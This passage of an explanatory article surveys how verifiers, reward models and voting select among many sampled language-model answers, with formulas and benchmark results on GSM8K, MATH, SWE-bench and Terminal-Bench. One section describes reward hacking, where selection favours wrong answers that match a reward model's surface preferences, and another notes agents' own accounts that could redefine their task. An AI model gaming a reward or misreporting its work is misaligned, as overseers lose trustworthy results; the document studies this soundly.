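2. Place the threshold at its score, and let f be the false-accept rate there. For wrong candidates, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. The other N − 1 candidates all score lower with probability (1 − s)^(N − 1), where s = p × t(f) + (1 − p)f as before and t(f) is the height of the curve at f.
4. Any of the N candidates could be this top-scoring wrong one, so multiply by N and average over f.

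Best-of-N therefore has

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ (1 − s)^(N − 1) df

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For a perfect verifier, t(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to the ceiling, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

As N grows, the integral depends more and more on small values of f, where only the highest-scored answers pass the threshold. The limit is the same as for a yes-or-no verifier, except that the slope of the curve at its bottom left corner replaces t/f. If the curve starts above zero on the vertical axis, some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer, and accuracy approaches 100%.

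Two invented verifiers show how much this matters. Verifier A gives low, middle or top scores:

| Score from verifier A | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Share of wrong answers | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Verifier B gives a top score to 20% of correct answers and to no wrong ones, and gives everything else the same low score. The area under the curve is 0.88 for A and only 0.60 for B. With p = 0.2 and random choice among ties, best-of-N has the following accuracy:

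| Samples | Ceiling | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.2% | 23.2% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 53.4% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 31.8% | 77.4% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 20.1% | 99.6% |

With two samples, the verifier with the larger area under the curve is better, because the only pools that matter contain one correct and one wrong answer, but the order reverses with 32 samples. Dorner and colleagues prove that one can infer almost nothing about accuracy at large N from accuracy at small N. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as N grows, there are others that match it arbitrarily closely up to any chosen N and then end up at 0% or 100%. They observed a milder version of this on GSM8K with answers from Qwen3-1.7B, where verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well with few samples, but a clear gap opened with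 more.

The same theory covers rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is pt/s at that threshold, and it needs 1/s samples on average. In the yes-or-no example, it reaches 69.2% accuracy with an average of 3.8 samples, compared with 49.3% for best-of-4 using the same verdicts. Rejection sampling does better because it keeps drawing when the first few answers fail the threshold and stops early when one passes. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. The accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of samples grows. However, rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and the number of samples it needs is less predictable.

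### Why best-of-N can get worse as N grows

Best-of-N accuracy with verifier A peaks at eight samples and then falls nearly to the single-sample level. Most of the verifier's middle-scored answers are correct, so a moderately large pool helps. But only one in five of its top-scored answers is correct. A pool of 32 contains at least one top-scored answer 81% of the time, and best-of-N then returns one of these instead of an answer from the middle group.

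This decline is possible only if some higher score means a lower chance of being correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N never gets worse with more samples when the ROC curve is concave. Verifier A's curve is not concave, because it starts with a slope of 1 and then becomes much steeper.

Researchers call the decline reward hacking or overoptimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies it on GSM8K, notes that reward models can favour formatting and other surface patterns that have little to do with correctness. Wrong answers that show these patterns strongly may be rare, but a large enough pool will contain one. The effect doesn't require a very bad verifier. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the reward differs from the true objective by a controlled amount. Once the difference is large enough, error falls and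 then rises as N grows, so there is a best finite N.

The simplest remedy is to stop at that N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when the goal is responses that win pairwise comparisons. They also propose a variant that penalises unlikely responses and doesn't get worse as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) relates whether accuracy rises or falls to the highest scores that correct and wrong answers receive, and proposes stopping early. Stopping early reduced the decline in accuracy where there was one, but didn't raise accuracy on problems where more samples kept helping. Choosing N well requires some labelled problems, because the scores keep rising even when accuracy falls.

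### The limit of majority voting

Majority voting has a limit that does not depend on a verifier's errors. With enough samples, the most frequent answer is the one the generator is most likely to give. Bay and Yearick prove that the vote's accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems for which that answer is correct.

On problems where a wrong answer is the most common one, more samples make the vote worse. Suppose the generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and a different wrong answer on each remaining attempt. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and the vote over 1,000 is almost never right. The pass@N ceiling for this problem approaches 100% as N grows.

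Bay and Yearick measured the limit using 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. The ceiling reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ceiling was 100% and the vote levelled off at 87%.

The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. In the MATH-500 data, it got more than half on only 20% of the problems. A vote can therefore beat a fairly good verifier. If the generator is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, a large vote is right almost every time, while a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 cannot exceed 69.2%, because it judges each candidate separately and ignores agreement between them. If the wrong answers agree with each other, the verifier has the advantage.

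### Best-of-Majority

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods in *Best-of-Majority*. They first prove that neither is reliable at large N in the worst case. Voting fails when several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, and weighting the votes by reward doesn't fix this even if the rewards are exactly right.

The best-of-N result assumes that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on answers from the generator, with rewards between 0 and 1. This average allows large errors on rare answers. If a group of wrong answers has a total probability of 1/N, the reward model can overrate all of them by √(Nε²) while keeping its mean squared error at ε². N samples will contain at least one of these answers about 63% of the time, so the possible loss grows with √N. With ε² = 0.01 and 100 samples, √(Nε²) is already 1, the entire range of the reward, so even a small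 average error guarantees very little.

Best-of-Majority removes the rare answers before using the reward model:

1. Sample N solutions and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward.

The reward model's error on an answer with probability α or more is at most √(ε²/α), a bound that doesn't depend on N. Let q be the probability that the generator gives the correct answer. Di and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α and enough samples, the expected loss is at most about √(ε²/q) plus the reward model's error on the correct answer. In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

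The proof sets α to three quarters of q, but nobody knows q for a new problem. If α is too high, the filter discards the correct answer and the system can't reach the ceiling on that problem. If α is too low, the method reduces to best-of-N.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with Qwen3-4B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall as N grew from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority's stayed roughly level. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, best-of-N scored 83.6% and the vote 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4% depending on α, so at best it solved five more problems than the vote. The correct answer was among its ten highest-ranked answers on 90.2% of problems, so the ceiling was at least that high.

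### The same pool with increasingly unreliable verifiers

Verifiers usually differ in many ways at once, which makes the effect of their errors hard to isolate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* addresses this by making one verifier worse in a controlled way. Its billion-parameter generator answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times, and every verifier chose from these same answers. The original verifier was a program that compares each answer with the key, and the experiment flipped a set share of its verdicts at random. Another version ignored the answer and checked only whether the response had the required format.

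| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy | Share of the gap between pass@1 and the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample (pass@1) | 20.9% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| Exact verifier (the ceiling) | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |

A verifier that was right 90% of the time scored 24 points below the ceiling. One that was right 70% of the time did far worse than the vote.

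The accept-rate formula explains most of this. Flipping 10% of the verdicts means t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. On a question with 2 correct answers among the 32, the verifier accepts on average 1.8 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. If all questions had been equally hard, with p = 0.209, the formula would give 70% accuracy at a 10% flip rate and 38% at a 30% flip rate. Both figures are too high because the questions varied in difficulty. A Beta distribution of success rates that matches the observed pass@1 and ceiling gives about 52% and 32%, closer to the measured 53.1% and 28.7%.

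The format check failed instead because it accepted correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. In a separate test of the same model and prompt, 94% of all responses had the required format, as did about 93% of the wrong ones. Choosing among the accepted answers was therefore little better than choosing at random.

The experiment also used the damaged verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning, where random errors mattered much less. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from exact verdicts, though only one run used the exact verifier. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas selection picks a single answer to each question. The format check was a poor reward in training too, producing only 16% to 30% of the gain, because its errors were systematic.

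## Where the gap was large, did better verifiers close it?

Better verifiers usually closed only part of the gap. On real software issues, the verifiers described below recovered about a quarter of the gap between pass@1 and the ceiling. On some mathematics and science questions, they recovered more than half. Only exact verifiers, such as programs that check formal proofs, are certain to reach the ceiling.

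### A ceiling that rose without the score

Brown and colleagues give the best-known example of a large gap. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried three ways of choosing among them: majority vote, best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, and a vote that weights each answer by its reward. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the ceiling rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

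The extra 15.5 points in the ceiling come from problems that the generator almost never solves, where even a verifier with a low false-accept rate accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. The higher ceiling therefore shows what a nearly perfect verifier could gain, but is a poor guide to the gain from a verifier that is better but still makes errors.

A better verifier would still have had well-reasoned answers to choose from. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them.

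In the same study, the proof checker for Lean does reach the ceiling. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The checker accepts valid proofs and rejects all others, so accuracy with N attempts on problems stated in Lean is exactly pass@N. The study also reports 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts, but it used the benchmark's own tests to pick out the correct patches, and a developer with an unfixed bug usually has no such tests.

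### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with existing verifiers. Their system, Weaver, combines reward models and judge models, none of which is reliable alone. They used 33 verifiers, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

The success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence. Weights learned from a fully labelled dataset beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. But labels are expensive, and accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when the weights were learned from only 1% of them.

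Weaver avoids most of the labelling by estimating each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree:

1. Put all scores on a common scale, turn each into a vote to accept or reject, and drop the least reliable verifiers.
2. Use a few labelled questions, about 1% of the test set, to estimate what share of the answers is correct.
3. Find the verifier accuracies that best explain how often each verifier accepts an answer and how often each pair agrees.
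4. Combine the votes on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and return the answer with the highest probability.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose verifier i is right with probability aᵢ, on correct and wrong answers alike, and the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement between i and j = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

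With three verifiers, this gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, and every verifier is better than chance, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%.

The accuracies then determine the weights. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the 90% verifier accepts an answer, and the other two reject it. The odds that the answer is correct are 9 × (1/4) × (1/1.5), or 1.5 to 1, so the weighted combination favours the answer even though two of the three verifiers rejected it.

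With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average gains over pass@1 of 14.5 points for 70B generators and 17.9 points for 8B generators. They also say the selection gap shrank by 14.5%, but this appears to be the same gain in points, not the share of the gap that Weaver closed.

If the averages cover the same benchmarks, pass@1 was about 73.2%. The ceiling can't exceed 100%, so the gap between them was at most 26.8 points. Weaver gained 14.5 points, or at least 54% of that gap.

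This gain came from better scoring, since the verifiers judged the question and answer as written and ran no new checks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined scores. It cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97% while keeping 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, so most of the useful evidence was already in the text.

### Agreement between different models

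Weaver uses a form of cross-model consensus, treating agreement between verifiers built from different models as evidence that they are right. A selector can also look for agreement between models on the answers themselves. In the earlier example, a majority vote over many samples fails because the generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. Suppose a second model is also right 30% of the time but gives a different wrong answer 40% of the time. In a vote that pools equal numbers of answers from both models, the correct answer gets 30% and each of these wrong answers gets only 20%.

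The second model's answers change the ceiling if the system can return them. To use consensus purely as a selector, the system can count the second model's votes but return only answers from the original pool.

The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If both prefer the same wrong answer, pooling their votes doesn't help. Shared mistakes also distort the accuracy estimates in the simplified version of Weaver's method. Suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time, and the other two are identical copies that are right 80% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the equations estimate their accuracy at 100% and the better verifier's at 74%. Real models fall somewhere between independence and copying, as the errors shared by Iyengar's judges on MATH-500 show.

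### When correct answers do not match

Consensus also requires correct answers to match, and they may not when a question has several valid answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in causal reasoning. A typical question gives a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. It then asks for a set of variables to control for when measuring the effect of one variable on another, and several sets may be valid.

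In their example, 60% of the samples are valid but split equally among four different sets, while the other 40% all give the same invalid set. Each valid set gets 15% of the votes, so the invalid set wins a vote over many samples. With only eight samples, a perfect verifier would return a valid set 99.9% of the time.

Vaidya and colleagues built CALVER, a symbolic checker that needs no training. The generator fills in a form with six fields, including the graph, its proposed method and its final answer. CALVER tests each field by fixed rules and checks whether the proposed set meets the formal criterion on the graph. It then returns the answer that passed the most tests, or the earliest of these if there is a tie.

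On 126 problems from the CLEAR benchmark, CALVER reached 42.1%. The vote, a reward model, a judge model and the generator's own confidence all scored near 30% on the same candidate pools. A judge with 72 billion parameters still scored lower than CALVER.

Across 576 pools that contained a valid answer, CALVER corrected 197 of the vote's errors and introduced 54 new ones, which raised selection accuracy on these pools by about 25 points. In 226 of the pools, the single most common answer was invalid, and CALVER returned a valid answer in 68.6% of these.

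It missed the rest even though the checker and the grader use the same test of validity on this benchmark. This may be because a valid answer with missing fields in its form can score lower than an invalid answer with a well-filled form.

The shared test makes this benchmark unusually favourable to CALVER. It is still a fair method of selection, because the question supplies the graph and anyone can run the test without the answer key. In these cases, the improvement came from exact calculation using information in the question. Vaidya and colleagues also report an advantage when the generator had to build the graph from a written description. There, the grader used the true graph, which CALVER could not see.

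### Finer scores from the same verifier

Many recent selection studies concern agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. Each candidate is a whole run, and the verifier usually reads its transcript. A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives two plausible-looking runs the same score.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible score before writing one. A normal judge reports only the most likely score, whereas LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all the possible scores, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives one run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.9 and 4.6.

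The full score averages over several criteria and repeated judgements as well:

R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(v) φ(v)

where C is the number of criteria, K the number of repetitions, p(v) the probability of the score symbol v, and φ(v) its numerical value. The sum runs over all criteria, repetitions and score symbols.

Kwok and colleagues tested each part on pairs of one successful and one failed run from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent performs through a command line. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing would pick the successful run half the time.

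- Going from one score level to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Going from one judgement to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- Splitting correctness into three criteria (whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output was in the right form, and whether the logs showed errors) gave 78.3%. Any one of the criteria alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%.

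On one database task, finer scores favoured the successful run more often but sometimes ranked the failed run higher. The successful run compared its faster query with the original on the real database, while the failed run used an altered copy. Over 100 judgements, ordinary scores from 1 to 5 favoured the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would give 56 correct choices on average. Averaging over the same five scores removed the ties and gave 69 correct choices and 31 wrong ones. A 20-level scale also removed the ties and gave 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones.

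Comparing every pair of candidates becomes expensive in a large pool, so Kwok and colleagues use a shorter tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, so any preference for a position tends to cancel out.
2. Choose the few candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and compare the pivots with each other.
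4. Return the candidate with the best average result.

The tournament mainly saves computation. In a test with 20 runs per task and a pass@1 of 52.64%, comparing all pairs reached 67.42%. The tournament reached 67.13% with nine pivots and 27% fewer comparisons, and 66.17% with three pivots and 64% fewer.

For the main Terminal-Bench V2 result, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. Pass@1 was 83.1%, the verifier's picks scored 86.5%, and the ceiling was 92.1%. The verifier closed 38% of the gap between pass@1 and the ceiling, but this was about three tasks out of a possible eight. Kwok and colleagues also report a ceiling of 98.9% from pooling runs across the benchmark's whole leaderboard, which doesn't apply here because the verifier didn't have access to most of those runs.

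On the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the pool held one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Their mean accuracy was 76.1%, the verifier's picks scored 78.2%, and the ceiling was 84.4%, so the verifier closed 25% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, scored 76.8% alone. Compared with using only that model, the verifier's picks solved seven more issues out of a possible 38, or 18%.

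The same method gained more in competition mathematics, raising accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. Because the pass@N ceiling cannot exceed 100%, the verifier closed at least 65% of the gap on AIME and at least 44% on HMMT.

Kwok and colleagues point out that finer scores give the verifier no new information about a run. Its judgement can still improve if a stronger model analyses the same transcripts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received a written analysis by GPT-5.5 before scoring, it ranked 81.2% of pairs correctly with 16 repetitions, compared with 77.5% without it.

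### Software agents with 32 attempts

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap with smaller models in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. They trained three versions of an agent called SWE-HERO, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and ran each 32 times on every issue in SWE-bench Verified. Four publicly available verifiers then scored the runs. Each verifier read a run's transcript and proposed patch, and its score was the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the patch resolved the issue.

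For the 7-billion-parameter agent, pass@1 was 50.0%, the best verifier's picks scored 57.9%, and the ceiling was 76.0%. The verifier added 7.9 points, or about 40 issues, but failed to pick a correct attempt for another 90 issues that had one. The gain was 5.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter agent and 4.5 points for the largest.

These gains are slightly overstated because they use the best of four verifiers for each agent, picked after the results were known. The weakest verifier added only 2.9 points for the smallest agent. Size didn't explain which verifier did best. Two of the four came from the same family, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They tied on the smallest agent, the 30-billion verifier was 0.4 points better on the middle agent, and the 8-billion verifier was 0.6 points better on the largest agent.

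Ludwig and colleagues conclude that current public verifiers cannot distinguish good patches from bad ones precisely enough, and they leave better reward models to future work. Their experiment doesn't show whether the transcripts contain enough evidence for a better verifier to succeed. An agent's transcript often includes the results of tests it ran, but if the agent never tested an important case, the verifier has to predict how the patch would behave without a test result.

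### Giving the verifier new evidence

In such cases, a verifier that can run code can test the candidates instead of guessing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reading transcripts with running checks on the same candidates. These were five runs, released by Kwok and colleagues, for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. At least one run succeeded on 86 tasks, and all five succeeded on 50 of those, leaving 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs.

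Sun and colleagues replayed the recorded commands to recreate the files and programs that each run had left behind. Their verifier then works in four steps:

1. One language model breaks the agent's account of its work into separate claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing that account, so the agent cannot redefine the task.
2. Other models plan and run checks in the recreated environment, such as inspecting files or executing the program.
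3. A further model reviews whether each check was adequate and properly carried out.
4. A fixed rule turns the results into a verdict and ranks the candidates, with verified runs at the top and refuted ones at the bottom.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, this verifier succeeded on 80 of the 89 tasks. When the same model scored transcripts with Kwok and colleagues' method, it succeeded on 74. The ceiling was 86, so running checks closed half of the 12-task gap between transcript scoring and the ceiling.

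Three things weaken this comparison. The transcript scorer used written scores instead of token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues had already reached about 78 tasks on the same runs, only two fewer than the new verifier, using token probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sun and colleagues also count a task as solved if any of the candidates tied for first place is correct, although a deployed system would have to choose one. Finally, the new verifier has access to the files but also divides the work among six model roles, so the experiment shows that the whole system helped, but not how much of the gain came from running code.

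The six remaining failures show that new evidence has limits too. In two cases, the verifier based its checks on something the agent had produced and approved a failed run. In two others, it interpreted a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the last two, it couldn't carry out the decisive checks, one of which required an image-segmentation model that would not run in the test environment.

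Running checks can also expose grading mistakes in the benchmark. One task asked for a fast program to compute a property of a matrix. The benchmark's tests checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and they accepted the submitted program. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the program broke the condition stated in the task. The verifier is right to reject such a program, but doing so can lower its score and widen its measured gap.

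### The results side by side

The table lists the results for individual benchmarks where the ceiling was measured. The baseline is pass@1, except in the last row, where it is transcript scoring by the same verifier model. For MATH, pass@1 is the average accuracy that Bay and Yearick calculated from the same logs.

| Benchmark and generator | N | Baseline | Selected answers | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered | What the verifier used |
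|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Brown and colleagues) | 100 | 27% | 40.5% | 82.9% | 24% | Votes or reward scores |
| The same | 10,000 | 27% | 41.4% | 98.4% | 20% | Votes or reward scores |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 (Kwok and colleagues) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% | Finer scores from transcripts |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models (Kwok and colleagues) | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% | Finer scores from transcripts |
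| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-HERO-7B (Ludwig and colleagues) | 32 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% | Transcripts and patches |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-HERO-14B | 32 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% | Transcripts and patches |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-HERO-32B | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% | Transcripts and patches |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Sun and colleagues) | 5 | 83.1% | 89.9% | 96.6% | 50% | Transcripts and new checks |

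The two Terminal-Bench shares rest on very few tasks. In the GPT-5.5 result, one more or one fewer correct pick would move the share by about 12 points. The SWE-bench Verified results are steadier, with verifiers recovering between 23% and 30% of the gap, although the generators, the verifiers and the number of attempts all differed.

Closing part of the remaining gap would have taken a much more accurate verifier. On the issues that SWE-HERO-7B solved at least once in 32 attempts, a random pick was right 66% of the time and the best verifier's pick 76%. Across all issues, selection added 8 points, far less than the 26-point gap would suggest if read as a forecast.

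## Why does an already accurate model leave a verifier little to gain?

A verifier can change the result only on mixed problems, and an accurate generator leaves few of them. If a better generator writes eight answers to each of the 100 problems in the earlier benchmark, all eight might be correct on 90 problems and all eight wrong on 4, leaving only 6 mixed. The verifier still picks a correct answer on 70% of the mixed problems, compared with 50% for the majority vote.

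The vote now scores 93% and the ceiling is 96%, so even a perfect verifier would add only 3 points. The verifier scores 94.2%, which still recovers 40% of that headroom, but its gain has dropped from 6 points to 1.2.

If a generator solves a problem with probability p, its pool of N answers contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With eight samples, that is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.95 and 8% at p = 0.99. Mixed pools become more common with more samples, and at p = 0.99 they make up 47% of pools of 64. But the vote gets nearly all of these right, so they add almost nothing to the headroom.

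A stronger generator also tends to gain less from extra samples. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan et al., 2025) compared two generators on MATH-500. Between 8 and 128 samples, the ceiling rose by 27.4 points for the weaker generator, MetaMath-Mistral-7B (from 53.0% to 80.4%), and by 16.4 points for the stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 73.8% to 90.2%). Best-of-N with the paper's own reward model gained 6.0 points for the weaker generator and 3.6 for the stronger.

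The paper attributes these results to the stronger generator already producing correct answers in small pools. That explains why its ceiling rises more slowly, but not why the best-of-N scores are flat. At 128 samples, the reward model scored 56.6%, which is 33.6 points below the ceiling. This generator was far from saturated on MATH-500, and the reward model's errors held the score down.

### When overriding the vote does harm

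Near saturation, a verifier can easily lose more problems than it wins. Its gain over the vote is

gain = A × r − B × h

where A is the share of problems on which the vote is wrong but the pool contains a correct answer (the headroom), and r is the share of those that the verifier gets right. B is the share of problems that are mixed and that the vote gets right, and h is the share of those on which the verifier picks a wrong answer. As a generator improves, A shrinks towards zero. B can stay large for much longer, because a single wrong answer is enough to make a pool mixed.

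Suppose the vote is right on 95 of 100 problems, and 30 of those 95 also have incorrect candidates. Of the 5 problems the vote gets wrong, 2 have a correct candidate. If a verifier picks a correct candidate on 1 of those 2 problems but an incorrect one on 2 of the 30, it is right on 29 of the 32, or 91%. Yet it gets only 94 of the 100 problems right, one fewer than the vote.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* shows both terms in real data. Its verifier is a language model trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the final answer. It scores a candidate highly if the candidate's reasoning is probable given its answer. The generator, a version of Qwen3-0.6B, answered each question 32 times, and 472 GSM8K questions were mixed.

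| Mixed GSM8K questions | Number | Verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Correct answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| All | 472 | 76.5% | 75.4% |

The verifier gained about 27 questions in the first group and lost about 23 in the second, so its overall advantage was within the noise. With the same gains, losing about 8% of the second group instead of 7% would have erased that advantage.

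The same study found no such harm on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target. The verifier scored 99.5% and the vote 99.1% where correct answers were in the majority, compared with 92.9% and 38.8% where they were in the minority. A whole expression reveals much more about the reasoning behind it than the single number that answers a GSM8K question, which probably made the verifier more reliable.

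Larger models show the same problem. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, sampled 12 answers per problem from Qwen3-235B. On MATH-500, the vote was right on 476 of 500 problems and the ceiling was 493, so a perfect verifier could have got 17 more right. Three of the four trained verifiers did worse than the vote. The weakest, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, got 464 problems right, so it must have overturned at least 12 correct votes. The best got 478. None of the four was a poor verifier by the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on these problems. In *Selecting or Solving?*, no verifier beat a vote that was already more than about 87% accurate.

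### Errors by strong generators are harder to detect

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) considers a generator that is already 99% accurate. A verifier can add at most one percentage point, and the few remaining wrong answers are likely to be subtle, so only a very strong verifier would catch them. Some of them may actually be correct, since answer keys contain errors too.

Song and colleagues used four Qwen-2 models, each as both generator and verifier. Every generator wrote 128 answers to each GSM8K question. The verifier reasoned about each answer and gave it a score from 1 to 10, and the system kept only the answers that scored well enough. The table gives the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers, in points. They call this difference the "generation-verification gap", which is different from the selection gap.

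| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

With each of these verifiers, the gain shrinks as the generator gets larger. The smallest verifier lowered the largest generator's accuracy by 3.1 points. But these figures combine two effects, because a larger generator makes fewer errors and its errors are harder to spot.

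Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come closer to separating the two. They used 15 models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and had each one judge answers from all 15, including itself. To compare how well verifiers caught errors, they used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Verifiers accepted most correct answers whichever model had written them.

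The false-accept rate f rose from 0.32 for the weaker generator to 0.83 for the stronger one. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds of being right by about 3.1 for the weaker generator and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. On a problem that both generators solve 70% of the time, an accepted answer would be right 88% of the time for the weaker generator and 74% for the stronger one. Both have the same room for improvement, but the verifier would add 18 points for the weaker generator and 4 for the stronger one.

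Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistakes generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or make visible errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early on, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. A separate judge model counted fewer surface errors in solutions from stronger generators.

Zhou and colleagues also fixed GPT-4o as the verifier and measured its gain on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. The gain peaked for weak-to-medium generators. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterward. For strong generators, the gain never exceeded about 10 points, even on problems of medium difficulty for those generators. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference for strong generators.

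Both studies measure gains against the average accuracy of all the answers. Gains over the vote would usually be smaller, since a vote already removes many scattered errors. The verifiers are also far weaker than today's best models, which may well catch errors that GPT-4o missed. The decline with generator strength is therefore better evidence than the exact rates.

### A small gap can also come from repetitive answers

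A generator that gives nearly the same answer every time also leaves few mixed problems, even if it is inaccurate. The table compares such a generator with the two from the 100-problem example. In all three cases, the vote gets half of the mixed problems right and the verifier gets 70%.

| Generator | All correct | Mixed | None correct | Vote | Verifier | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 20 | 65% | 71% | 80% |
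| Accurate | 90 | 6 | 4 | 93% | 94.2% | 96% |
| Repetitive | 60 | 6 | 34 | 63% | 64.2% | 66% |

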